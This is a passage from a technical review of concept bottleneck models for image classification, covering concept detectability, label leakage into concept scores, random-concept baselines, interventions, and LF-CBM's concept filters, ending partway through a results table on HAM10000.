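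They measured detection with normalised AP, which calculates precision as if every concept and class were equally common. For CUB, they set this frequency to 1 in 200 because the dataset has 200 species. The median normalised AP was 2.3% for the CUB concepts and 65.9% for the species. They repeated the test on Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects, parts and textures that researchers often use to explain scene classifiers. There the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the 365 kinds of scene.

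The pattern also held for the concepts that mattered most to individual predictions. The class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door". All ten scenes examined had at least one concept that was harder to learn than the scene itself, though several also had easier ones.

The normalised AP of 2.3% looks worse than it is because it is calculated as if the concept were present in only 1 in 200 images. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the images with a concept and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Its precision, the share of flagged images that have the concept, is 77% when the concept is present in 30% of images but under 4% when it is present in 1 in 200. If detector scores follow a normal distribution, a normalised AP of 2.3% corresponds to an AUC between 0.75 and 0.80. The median CUB concept was therefore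 detectable, but much harder to detect than the species.

The comparison also favoured the classes, whose scores came from networks trained to predict them, while the concept detectors used features trained for a different task. This does not explain the result for scenes, because using features from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference.

Noisy labels could account for much of the gap on CUB. In the example where a tenth of the labels are wrong and the concept is present in 10% of images, a perfect detector would have a normalised AP of about 9%. Saralajew and colleagues trained three models on the same 112 CUB concepts. Average AUC was 0.64 to 0.70 with the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph and 0.83 to 0.90 with the majority-vote labels for each species. Part of that improvement must come from the models recognising the species, so the difference overstates the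 effect of noise.

Newer backbones have not solved the problem. Yan and colleagues compared 13 CBMs using ViT-L/14, a much larger CLIP model. The best mean AP for CUB concepts was 32%, although the same model identified 86% of the species correctly. On the five other datasets with outlined or located concepts, the best model reached between 73% and 99%. These are ordinary AP values and cannot be compared directly with the 2.3%. The 99% was for FunnyBirds, whose labels are exact because a program drew the birds. Bird parts are evidently not inherently hard to detect, though the generated parts come in far fewer varieties than real plumage. The CUB labels and photographs probably explain most of the difference.

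Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the classes. This makes sense for explaining an existing black-box model, which is unlikely to recognise bedrooms by detecting beds if beds are harder to recognise. The rule seems too strict for a CBM, which has to compute its label from the concept scores, because a concept can improve the prediction even if it is harder to detect than the label. Hard concepts do make leakage more likely, since a jointly trained detector may learn to recognise the class instead if that is easier.

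### What detection errors cost

The cost is easy to calculate for one binary concept and two equally common classes. Let a be the accuracy of predicting the label from the true concept, and d the accuracy of the detector. Assume that errors are symmetric and that the detector's errors do not depend on the label. The final prediction is right when both steps are right or when both are wrong, so its accuracy is

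ad + (1 − a)(1 − d) = 1/2 + 2(a − 1/2)(d − 1/2)

A concept with a = 0.9 and d = 0.7 gives 66%, while one with a = 0.7 and d = 0.95 gives 68%. The second concept is the better choice, despite being the weaker sign, because the model detects it more reliably. The first would match it if its detector improved from 70% to 72.5%, and a few hundred more labels might be enough to achieve this.

The formula also works for a rare concept, or for a detector with more false negatives than false positives, if d is the detector's balanced accuracy. Using plain accuracy would greatly overstate the value of a concept such as an irregular hilum.

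Several visible signs can make up for the loss of a strong one. If three concepts each predict the label with 68% accuracy after detection, and their errors are independent within each class, a majority vote is right 76% of the time. Real signs of the same disease usually overlap, so the gain will be smaller.

A detector's errors often depend on the label. For example, it may miss a sign mainly in mild cases, where the sign is faint. The errors then contain information about the label, which is a form of leakage and can raise accuracy above the value from the formula.

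Detection errors also distort the weights that people read to understand a linear label predictor. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar point to a standard result from regression with noisy inputs. If a concept score equals the true value plus independent noise, its weight shrinks by the factor

σ² / (σ² + σ_noise²)

where σ² is the variance of the true concept and σ_noise² is the variance of the noise. With equal variances, the weight falls to half its proper size. The factor is exact when the noisy concept is uncorrelated with the others. When it is correlated with them, its weight shrinks further and theirs change too.

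Suppose a label depends only on bone spurs, with a weight of 1, and joint space narrowing has no effect of its own but correlates with bone spurs at 0.6. Both have a variance of 1. If the bone spur scores contain noise with a variance of 1, least squares gives bone spurs a weight of 0.39 and narrowing a weight of 0.37. These weights are right for predicting the label from the noisy scores, but someone reading the model would wrongly conclude that the two signs matter about equally in the disease.

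Independent training avoids this distortion because the label predictor learns from true concept values. But at test time the predictor relies too heavily on unreliable concept scores, which may be why independent training did slightly worse than sequential training on the knee X-rays.

### Benchmarks that vary the two failures separately

In a real dataset, it is hard to tell how much accuracy is lost to missing concepts and how much to poor detection. Skirzyński and colleagues built two synthetic benchmarks that let them control each separately. The images are much simpler than medical ones, so the mechanisms are more likely than the exact percentages to carry over to real tasks.

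In the first benchmark, a model sorts cartoon robots into two types, "Glorps" and "Drents". A known rule sets the probability of each type from the robot's body parts, including whether its feet are pointy or flat. One concept list includes this distinction. Another names the six foot shapes in the training images instead, to imitate what annotators might write down after seeing a limited sample. But 40% of the test robots have one of four other shapes, so all six foot concepts are false for them.

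| Concept list | Accuracy with detected concepts | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Includes pointy or flat feet | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Names only the six foot shapes seen in training | 77.6% | 85.7% |

The "after correction" column gives the accuracy when a simulated person supplies the true value of every concept for robots whose predicted type is likely enough to change as a result. Correction adds about eight points with either list, and the better list adds six or seven points with or without correction. The standard CBM exceeded the black-box model's 88% only with both the better list and correction. With the incomplete list, even the corrected model classified only 77% of the robots with unfamiliar feet correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

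Most of the detection problem came from one concept, the knees, so an average over concepts can mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues compared a simulated expert with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, an older and small Google model, as sources of corrections. Both gave the right value for about 80% of the concepts. But the expert was equally reliable on all of them, while the language model was at chance on the knees, even with a larger image of 224 pixels. The expert's corrections achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, and the language model's achieved only 11%. When the researchers swapped only the answers about the knees, the two results swapped as well.

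A concept that the detector cannot find is worth removing from a fully automatic model, but may be worth keeping if a person will enter its value. When Skirzyński and colleagues forced the weight for knees to zero, accuracy before correction rose because the label predictor no longer used a meaningless score. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, instead of about eight.

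Builders can make the same comparison on real data by replacing detected concepts with recorded ones. On Derm7pt, a set of close-up skin images with seven concepts labelled by clinicians, this raised a CBM's accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. On the first 25 species of CUB, using the crowdworkers' labels for each photograph, it raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, though that figure comes from a single training run. In both cases, the recorded concepts contained much information that the detectors missed.

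The second benchmark shows how small errors add up when a label depends on many concepts. A model decides whether a completed Sudoku board is valid. There are 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block, and each is true if that row, column or block contains every digit once. The board is valid only if all 27 are true. Skirzyński and colleagues drew the same kind of board at 50 pixels per cell, where the handwriting is legible, and at 10 pixels, where it is hard to read.

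| | 50 pixels per cell | 10 pixels per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Digits read correctly | 99.7% | 98.9% |
| Concepts detected correctly | 97.5% | 92.3% |
| Boards with at least one wrong concept | 25% | 59% |
| Boards the CBM could label without help | 80% | 59% |

If concept errors were independent, the share of boards with at least one wrong concept would be 1 − (1 − ε)²⁷, where ε is the error rate per concept. This gives 50% and 89%, well above the observed figures. The errors cluster because one misread digit can affect its row, column and block at once. Even so, a drop of five percentage points in concept accuracy more than doubled the share of boards with an error.

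The last row of the table shows how many boards the model could label while aiming for 99% accuracy, with the rest left to a person. When a person supplied the true value of every concept on the remaining boards, the CBM could label 88.5% of all boards at either resolution. The loss at 10 pixels therefore came from detecting the concepts poorly, and sharper images would recover it without changing the concepts.

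## Ruling out accuracy that does not come from the concepts

A concept list can pass both tests and still contribute little to the model. A CBM can become accurate without relying on what its concepts mean, so accuracy alone cannot show which of two lists is better. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) filled a concept layer with random numbers, left it untrained and fitted only a label predictor on top. This model identified 68.9% of the test birds in CUB. LF-CBM, an established method in which a language model writes the concepts, reached 53.5% with the same backbone and the same limit of about five concepts per species.

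### How label information gets into the scores

A concept score between 0 and 1 carries more information than a yes or no. In the digit experiment of Mahinpei and colleagues, the scores for "is a four" and "is a five" helped predict parity in a dataset without fours or fives. Both scores correlated with the direction along which those images vary most (−0.72 and −0.67), and that direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. Meaningless concepts defined by random planes through the input space also leaked information about the label, and the leakage grew with the number of planes.

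Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training loss rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not penalise anything else the score contains. In the worst case, a score could encode the whole image. They add a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information about image X that score Zⱼ still holds once the value of concept Cⱼ is known. The penalty can reduce this extra information, but it cannot supply information that the concept list lacks.

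The hard concepts that Havasi and colleagues proposed help less when the concept labels identify the class. Saralajew and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the concept scores of a CBM trained on CUB's species-level concept labels, and it identified 69.0% of the birds. Rounding every score to yes or no lowered this only to 68.5%. When the CBM was trained on labels for each photograph, rounding lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 52.1%.

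### Two linear layers in a row

Many CBMs built on vision-language models compute the concept scores as W_c z, where z is the backbone's feature vector and W_c a matrix with one row per concept. A linear label predictor with weights W_F and intercept b then gives

W_F(W_c z) + b = (W_F W_c) z + b

Multiplying the two matrices gives a single matrix, so the model is an ordinary linear classifier on the backbone's features. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) call this the linearity problem in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their linear CBMs exceeded 85% accuracy on ImageNet100, a photograph dataset with 100 classes, even when the "concepts" were either random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from an article on Roman law.

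A short concept list still restricts such a classifier, because the label predictor can combine only the directions that the concepts provide. Srivastava and colleagues calculated how quickly this restriction disappears. Take any linear function of d features with weights w, and approximate it from k random concept directions. The expected squared error is at most

λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and 0 for k ≥ d

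where λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. With 512 features that vary equally in every direction, 256 random concepts already recover half of the function's variance, and 512 recover all of it. The random strings in Tapli and colleagues' set numbered 2,500, more than the 2,048 features of their backbone, so the size of the list put no limit on the classifier.

Tapli and colleagues add a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero, inside the concept detector. This makes the detector nonlinear, which prevents the two layers from collapsing into one. On ImageNet100, replacing relevant concepts with irrelevant ones then lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from about 85% to roughly 60%, where guessing gives 1%. The detector's scores for meaningless strings still depend on the image and can still separate the classes. Tapli and colleagues ask for further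 leakage tests on their final models, which they train partly to imitate a black-box classifier.

### Concepts labelled only on their own class

Leakage can also come from the concept labels. In Srivastava and colleagues' VLG-CBM, a language model lists visual features for each class. Grounding DINO, a network that finds objects matching a phrase, then searches each training image for the features listed for that image's class. VLG-CBM labels every other concept absent, even if the image shows it.

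Suppose the language model lists "hooked beak" for an albatross but not for a hawk. Grounding DINO will then never check a hawk photograph for a hooked beak, so the concept label will be positive only for albatrosses. A detector that learns this label learns to recognise albatrosses, and although labels for features listed for several classes leak less information about the class, they still indicate a group of classes rather than what the photographs show.

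The remedy is to look for every concept in every image, which takes a lot of computation. De Santis and colleagues estimated that doing this with Grounding DINO on ImageNet's 1.3 million training images would take about 300 days on one graphics processor.

### Replacing the concepts with random words

The quickest way to expose these problems is to replace the concept names with random words and rerun the whole procedure. De Santis and colleagues did this on CUB by putting "bird" in front of random dictionary words of three to eight letters, which gave phrases such as "bird pizza". The prefix made the annotating model more likely to find a match in at least some images. They kept the number of concepts the same and, for the original VLG-CBM, also kept the assignment of concepts to classes. For their own method, they withheld the example images that normally accompany each name, since these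 could reveal the original concept.

The original VLG-CBM came close to black-box accuracy using only one or two concepts per prediction, with either real concepts or random words. When De Santis and colleagues searched every image for every concept, accuracy fell with both, and the real concepts did slightly better than the random words as long as each prediction used few concepts.

The result to report is the difference in accuracy between real and random words under the same procedure. If the difference is small, the concept names contribute little, however high the accuracy. Experts cannot sensibly label photographs for random phrases such as "bird pizza", so for a hand-labelled list, the untrained random layer of Srivastava and colleagues is a more practical baseline. It should have one unit per concept.

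### Comparing models at equal sparsity

A comparison is fair only if the models use similar numbers of concepts, since even random concepts approach black-box accuracy when there are enough of them. Srivastava and colleagues measure this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class:

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[(W_F)ᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

C is the number of classes, and the bracket is 1 when concept j has a non-zero weight for class i. To reach a target NEC, they train the label predictor with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, relax the penalty step by step until the NEC is near the target, and then remove the smallest remaining weights. The table gives accuracy at an NEC of 5.

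| Dataset and backbone | Random layer | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5% | 56.5% | 65.7% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5% | 60.3% | 73.2% |
| CUB, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| CUB, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

The random layer is much less accurate than the named concepts in most rows, so a low NEC limits leakage. But the random layer is still far more accurate than guessing, and on CUB it does best with the backbone already trained to recognise bird species. The VLG-CBM accuracies also include whatever gain came from class information leaked by the class-by-class labelling, so their lead over the random layer overstates what the concepts contribute.

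Showing users only the five largest weights of a dense model does not replace training a sparse one. Srivastava and colleagues deleted all but the five largest weights per class on CUB. This changed 49% of LF-CBM's predictions and 81% and 98% of the predictions of two other methods, but only 0.12% of the predictions of VLG-CBM, which they had trained to an NEC of 5.

NEC is too strict for tasks with few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, and a yes-or-no diagnosis with a single output gets five. De Santis and colleagues therefore count the concepts that matter to each prediction. For image i, concept k contributes u = |score × weight| to a class. The number of contributing concepts (NCC) is the smallest number whose contributions add up to a share τ of the total, averaged over all N images and C classes:

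NCC_τ = (1/NC) Σᵢ Σᵣ min{κ : u₍₁₎ + … + u₍κ₎ ≥ τ Σₖ uₖ}

The contributions u₍₁₎, u₍₂₎ and so on run from largest to smallest for image i and class r. The following made-up melanoma model has one output and five concepts, with scores standardised to a mean of zero.

| Concept | Weight | Score, image A | Contribution | Score, image B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −3.0 | 4.5 |
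| Blue-white veil | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Regular network | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Streaks | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Dots | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Each column of contributions adds up to 5.0, and 95% of that is 4.75. Image A needs four concepts to reach 4.75 (3.0 + 1.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 4.9), and image B needs two (4.5 + 0.3 = 4.8). The NCC is the average of these two counts, 3, while the NEC is 5.

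In the random-word experiment, the original VLG-CBM came near black-box accuracy at an NCC of only about 1.5. De Santis and colleagues' own method was clearly more accurate than its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but about equally accurate from 10 upwards. Comparisons at 10 or more are therefore weak evidence about the concepts. Even at low NCC, random words did far better than chance, so sparsity reduces leakage but does not remove it.

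### Measuring leakage directly

If true concept labels are available, a builder can measure how much extra information the scores contain. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define two measures. Concepts-task leakage (CTL) is the excess information about the label that *CBM-Bench* also measures, with negative values set to zero:

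CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y))

Interconcept leakage (ICL) measures how much more two scores reveal about each other than the true values do:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ)))

The model's CTL is the average over concepts, and its ICL is the average over pairs of concepts. In the example with 500 malignant and 500 benign images, the irregular border provides 0.12 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1 bit. If the CBM's score for that border predicts the label correctly for 85% of the images in each class, the score provides at least 0.39 bits, so the border's CTL is at least 0.39 − 0.12 = 0.27.

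Parisini and colleagues compared these measures with the accuracy that models lost when all their concepts were corrected. Across eight datasets, CTL's correlation with this loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 on CUB and lowest on HAM10K, a set of skin lesion images. An older measure, the oracle impurity score, had a correlation of 0.44 on CUB and showed none on HAM10K.

They also used the measures to find out what causes leakage. Removing a large share of the concepts increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and giving a linear label predictor a nonlinear task increased it in 7 of 9. A CBM trained on a list that does poorly in the concept-only test will therefore probably also leak. A larger weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it.

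Testing a leakage measure requires cases in which the amount of leakage is known. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* uses synthetic data in which the label depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term, whose size the experimenter sets.

A score of zero does not show that a model's accuracy comes from its concepts. A detector that misses half of what a concept reveals about the label, and leaks the same amount from elsewhere, has a CTL of zero. The measures also cover only one concept or one pair at a time, so they can miss information spread thinly over many scores. Skirzyński and colleagues compared four kinds of model and found a CTL of 0.052 for the standard CBM. An energy-based model called ECBM had a CTL of only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

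### Correcting the concepts

Interventions test whether the label predictor uses the scores as their names suggest. Parisini and colleagues summarise the result as

S_int = A_reference − A_corrected

where A_reference is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on true concept values, and A_corrected is the accuracy of the CBM when all its scores are replaced by the true values. They trained two CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-drawn scenes with simple objects. Both predicted practically every concept and every label correctly. The first had an S_int of zero. The second, with a tenth of the weight on the concept loss, had an S_int of 0.67. Its scores were already on the right side of 0.5, so correction merely moved them to exactly 0 or 1, and this cost 67 points of accuracy. The label had depended on small differences between scores that stood for the same answer.

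A large drop in accuracy after correcting concepts is good evidence of leakage, but a gain does not rule it out. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which represent each concept by a vector instead of a single score, usually become more accurate when concepts are corrected because their training includes random corrections. On CUB, Parisini and colleagues found that the vector for a concept's correct value contained more information about the species than the vector for the wrong value. Correcting a concept can therefore give a CEM information about the label that is unrelated to the concept.

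Espinosa Zarlenga produced an even clearer case by training an ordinary black-box network to predict bird species when 22 of its neurons were set to the true values of 22 bird attributes. The loss had no term for predicting the attributes, and other neurons could also pass information to the species prediction. The network's accuracy still rose as he corrected more attributes, and the 22 neurons came to predict them with an average AUC of 0.81. He takes this as evidence that the training term aligns neurons with concepts. It also means that a model can respond well to correction while much of its accuracy comes from information outside the concepts.

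The replacement values also need to be chosen carefully. When scores are unbounded, as with logits, model builders usually use the 5th percentile of the observed scores for "absent" and the 95th for "present". Almudévar and colleagues object that if a score contains information beyond its concept, no single value corresponds to "present". Overwriting such a score also changes the leaked information.

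### Restricting and hiding parts of the image

None of these checks shows where in the image a concept score comes from. To test this on CUB, Saralajew and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, whose features cover most or all of the image, with BagNets, whose features each depend on one small square patch. They trained the detectors on species-level concept labels without using the species as a target, then froze the scores and fitted a linear classifier to them.

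| Backbone | Patch size in pixels | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Going from the whole image to 33-pixel patches lowered species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only five. Most of the lost species information therefore came from outside the patch that supported the concept. Some of the loss may have other causes, because a BagNet differs from ResNet-50 in more than patch size, and very small patches cannot show a shape or a pattern. Training BagNet-33 on the species label as well raised species accuracy to 55% and cut concept accuracy to 71%, which is consistent with leakage from joint training.

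The 42.8% is close to the 37.5% accuracy from the recorded concepts alone, but the detectors were not necessarily finding the right body parts. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each score peaked near the part its concept names, meaning within 15% of the diagonal of the box around the bird. This was true of 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. A bird's head identifies its species well, so when all birds of a species share the same concept labels, the head also predicts the colour of the wings and tail. Training on labels for each photograph instead changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts, although tails and legs stayed below 10%. Species accuracy from the scores fell to 25%.

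The last check is to hide the body part that a concept names and see whether the concept's score falls. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part and compared the effect with that of blurring a random area, since any blur makes a photograph unusual. In the BagNet-33 model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.44 on average, 0.36 more than a random blur did. In a CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the drop was 0.03, only 0.02 more than for a random blur. Yet blurring the part changed the CEM's predicted species in 19% of cases, and a person who looked only at the concept scores would see almost no reason for the change.

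A builder can do the same with X-rays by covering the joint margin and checking whether the "bone spur" score falls, then covering an area of the same size elsewhere for comparison. Someone has to mark the relevant region, but a few dozen images per concept are enough to reveal a score that barely changes.

### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga, who defends some leakage when the concept set is incomplete, adds that with such a set even a model without leakage gives incomplete explanations. He calls leakage benign if each concept's representation splits into a part C̄ᵢ that an intervention changes and a remainder Rᵢ, and two conditions hold:

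I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

The first means that the remainders together contain all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts. The second means that the part an intervention changes contains all the information concept i adds about the label beyond the other concepts. The subscript −i means all concepts except i.

The second condition is hard to enforce directly, so he relies on the loss term that penalizes wrong labels after correction, and expects the network to settle on the simplest solution, which uses the corrected values. For each bird species, he compared the concepts with the five largest weights in his model with 500 unnamed units to those in the model without the units. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, close to the 4.5 that matched between two training runs of the model without the units. When the model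 with the units was trained without the loss term, only 2.0 matched.

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example of the danger, in which a CBM recommends cancer treatment from concepts in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If the model encodes signs of spread in the score for tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade also overwrites those signs, and the recommendation changes for the wrong reason. Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions would prevent this error because the signs of spread would be in the remainder, but the clinician still could not see or check them.

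Leakage also makes it harder to choose between concept lists. According to Parisini and colleagues, removing up to 90% of the concepts from a CEM on CUB left its accuracy essentially unchanged.

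## Proposing new concepts in words and screening them

When an expert list fails the concept-only test, the quickest remedy is to write down more concepts. People can supply them, or a program can extract them from documents or a language model. Many of these phrases are unusable, so builders screen them before anyone labels images.

### Where new candidates come from

Experts can often supply more concepts than they first list. For *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), a radiologist supplied key phrases for several chest diseases. A program searched for these phrases in X-ray reports, skipping negative mentions, and the radiologist grouped them by meaning into 17 concepts. Rafferty and colleagues had a radiologist rate the association between each concept and each disease as strong, weak or absent. If a disease has no strongly associated concept,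 it makes sense to ask the expert for another. Experts tend to leave out what they recognise but don't put into words, and Gong, Zhang and Dou note in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) that handwritten lists may not cover a task fully.

Clinical reports contain far more phrases than an interview can produce. In *Auditable CT phenotyping through report-derived radiological observations*, Wu, Witschey and colleagues (2026) extracted 376,194 observations from CT reports and used them to examine predictors of 221 conditions coded in health records. The observation that best matched a predictor was often not evidence for the condition. One phrase about calcium in the aorta and coronary arteries was the best match for 20 conditions, including osteoporosis, urinary tract infection and major depressive disorder, probably because calcified arteries are common in old age. When Wu and colleagues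 restricted the observations for 86 eligible conditions to evidence that clinicians had specified, accuracy did not fall (the average AUC was 0.751, against 0.741 before). Reports also omit findings that the radiologist saw but did not think worth mentioning.

Guidelines are shorter and define their terms, which makes labelling easier. For example, BI-RADS, the standard for reporting breast imaging, sets out the terms for a lesion's shape and margin. Harmanani and colleagues used clinical guidelines in their work on breast images. However, guidelines leave out signs that the profession has not yet standardised.

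A language model can propose concepts from the class names alone. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3 for the most important features for recognising each class, the things most commonly seen around it, and its superclasses. It included two worked examples in the prompt, ran each prompt twice and pooled the answers. For a scuba diver, GPT-3's list included "a wet suit", "flippers" and "a diving tank". *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used two of the same prompts with GPT-4, and *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) also queried a language model class by class. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) has a language model describe each label when medical reports are not available.

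A language model prompted this way is not given the images. It lists what people write about a class, including causes, behaviour and treatment, and may miss the detail that separates two similar classes in a particular dataset. Its answers also vary from run to run. When Oikarinen and colleagues regenerated their ImageNet concept list, accuracy stayed almost the same (71.89% against 71.95%), but the concepts behind individual predictions often changed.

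Knowledge graphs, which store concepts and the relations between them, give more repeatable answers but cover specialised topics poorly. ConceptNet, a general-purpose graph, has no useful entry for a bird such as the groove-billed ani. Oikarinen and colleagues had to look up each word of a multi-word name separately, so "great white shark" produced concepts related to "great" and to "white". Their model identified 2.2% of the birds in CUB with ConceptNet's concepts and 74.3% with GPT-3's. On four other datasets, accuracy was only 0.1 to 1.5 points lower with ConceptNet's concepts. These small gaps are weak evidence about which list is better, because the model has two linear layers in a row and can be accurate with irrelevant concepts. In medicine, the RadLex and UMLS vocabularies are better starting points than ConceptNet, although they do not specify which terms matter for a task.

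### The five filters of Label-free CBM

Label-free CBM (LF-CBM), by Oikarinen and colleagues, passes its candidate concepts through five filters, which reduced 177 candidates to 142 on CIFAR-10. Many later methods copied these filters.

| Filter | A concept is dropped if | Dropped on CIFAR-10 | Examples | Problem addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | It has more than 30 characters | 3 | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | Hard to read |
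| Class names | Its text similarity to a class name is above 0.85 | 10 | "a car", "truck driver" | Restates the label |
| Duplicates | Its text similarity to a concept already kept is above 0.9 | 10 | "4 wheels", "a gasoline station" | Repeats another concept |
| Weak response | Its five highest CLIP scores average below 0.25 | 7 | "a mechanic", "long legs" | Not present in the images |
| Not learned | Its detector matches the CLIP scores with a similarity below 0.45 | 5 | "a bed", "a wheel" | Not detectable with this backbone |

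The length limit keeps explanations readable, but it works better for everyday objects than for medicine. A typical sign of basal cell carcinoma is a "small, pearly-white or flesh-colored bump on the skin", a phrase of 53 characters. *Stable Vision Concept Transformers for Medical Diagnosis* (2025) raises the limit to 40 characters and *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) raises it to 50, but both limits would still exclude this phrase. Shortening it to "pearly bump" makes more sense than deleting it.

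The class-name filter removes concepts that would predict the label without explaining it. Oikarinen and colleagues measure the similarity between concepts and class names by combining the CLIP text encoder with a general sentence encoder. Expert lists can benefit from the same check. For instance, the radiologist's 17 concepts include "effusion" for the diagnosis "pleural effusion".

The duplicate filter uses the same text similarity, so it removes concepts with similar wording but can keep differently worded concepts that provide the same information about the label.

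The fourth filter tries to remove concepts that are missing from the images. Its cut-off is 0.25 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 0.26 for CUB, and 0.28 for ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scenes. Oikarinen and colleagues lowered the cut-off for CIFAR because CLIP responds weakly to its tiny pictures. Even so, the filter dropped "legs" and "long legs" from a dataset with many pictures of horses and deer. For chest X-rays, *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* replaces CLIP with CXR-CLIP, a model trained on medical images, and drops a concept if its similarity to every training image is below 0.2.

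The last filter runs after the detector has been trained. LF-CBM fits one unit per concept on top of the backbone, so that the unit's scores q across the training images follow the concept's CLIP scores P. After standardising both sets of scores, it measures their similarity as

sim = (q³ · P³) / (‖q³‖ ‖P³‖)

Cubing each element gives the most weight to the images with the strongest responses. A value below 0.45 on validation images means the backbone's features cannot reproduce the CLIP scores. The filter tests agreement with CLIP, so a unit that reproduces CLIP's mistakes will pass.

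None of the five filters measures whether a concept helps predict the label, and Oikarinen and colleagues did not design them to raise accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 86.6% without any filters and 86.3% with all five. On ImageNet, the filters cut the list from 9,087 concepts to 4,380. Switching off any one filter other than the duplicate filter changed accuracy there by less than 0.1 points. Without the duplicate filter, accuracy was a point lower, but that model was also less sparse.

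The filters make most concepts recognisable in everyday photographs. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowdworkers the ten highest-scoring images for each ImageNet concept. The workers agreed that the concept's name fitted the images in 76% of ratings, compared with 65% for automatically named units of the original network. This test covers only the highest-scoring images, so it doesn't measure how often a detector misses a concept.

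### Label-free CBM in 2026 tests

LF-CBM was the first CBM to work at the scale of ImageNet. Its original accuracy was close to a black-box model's, but it used 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. De Santis and colleagues compared it with newer methods at an NCC of 5, or about five concepts per prediction. ISIC2018 contains close-up images of pigmented skin lesions in seven classes.

| Dataset | Black-box model | LF-CBM, NCC of 5 | LF-CBM, average over NCCs of 5 to 30 | Best CBM, NCC of 5 |
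|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.7% | 58.1% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| ISIC2018 | 79.4% | 61.4% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 62.2% | 69.1% | 72.2% |

De Santis and colleagues' own CBM, which takes its concepts from inside the black-box model, is the best CBM in all three rows. The wording of LF-CBM's concepts is probably not the only reason for the gap. The version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept also uses a language model's list, and it reached 69.1% on CUB at the same NCC. Better concept labels may explain part of the gap, although the two methods used different lists.

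LF-CBM is now more useful for its screening rules, which take little compute, than as a complete method. Oikarinen and colleagues warned that it works best on the kinds of images CLIP handles well. For medical datasets with human concept labels, they recommended methods that use those labels.

### Filters for visibility

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Bottleneck with Visual Concept Filtering for Explainable Medical Image Classification*, proposed a filter aimed at phrases that describe nothing visible. Their visual activation score is the standard deviation of a concept's CLIP scores over a set of images:

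V(c) = stdev of {CLIP score of c on image x}, over all images x

A phrase such as "considered to be low-risk" gets nearly the same CLIP score for every image, while the score for "dark brown or black mole with irregular borders" varies widely. Measuring this variation requires no labels. Kim and colleagues added this measure to LaBo, which takes 500 sentences per class from GPT-3, splits them into short concepts and selects those that distinguish the classes and cover a wide range of meanings.

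They tested the combination on HAM10000, a set of 10,015 close-up skin images in seven classes.

| Labelled images per class | LaBo | LaBo with V from skin images | LaBo with V from ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.5% | 53.2% | 48.5% |
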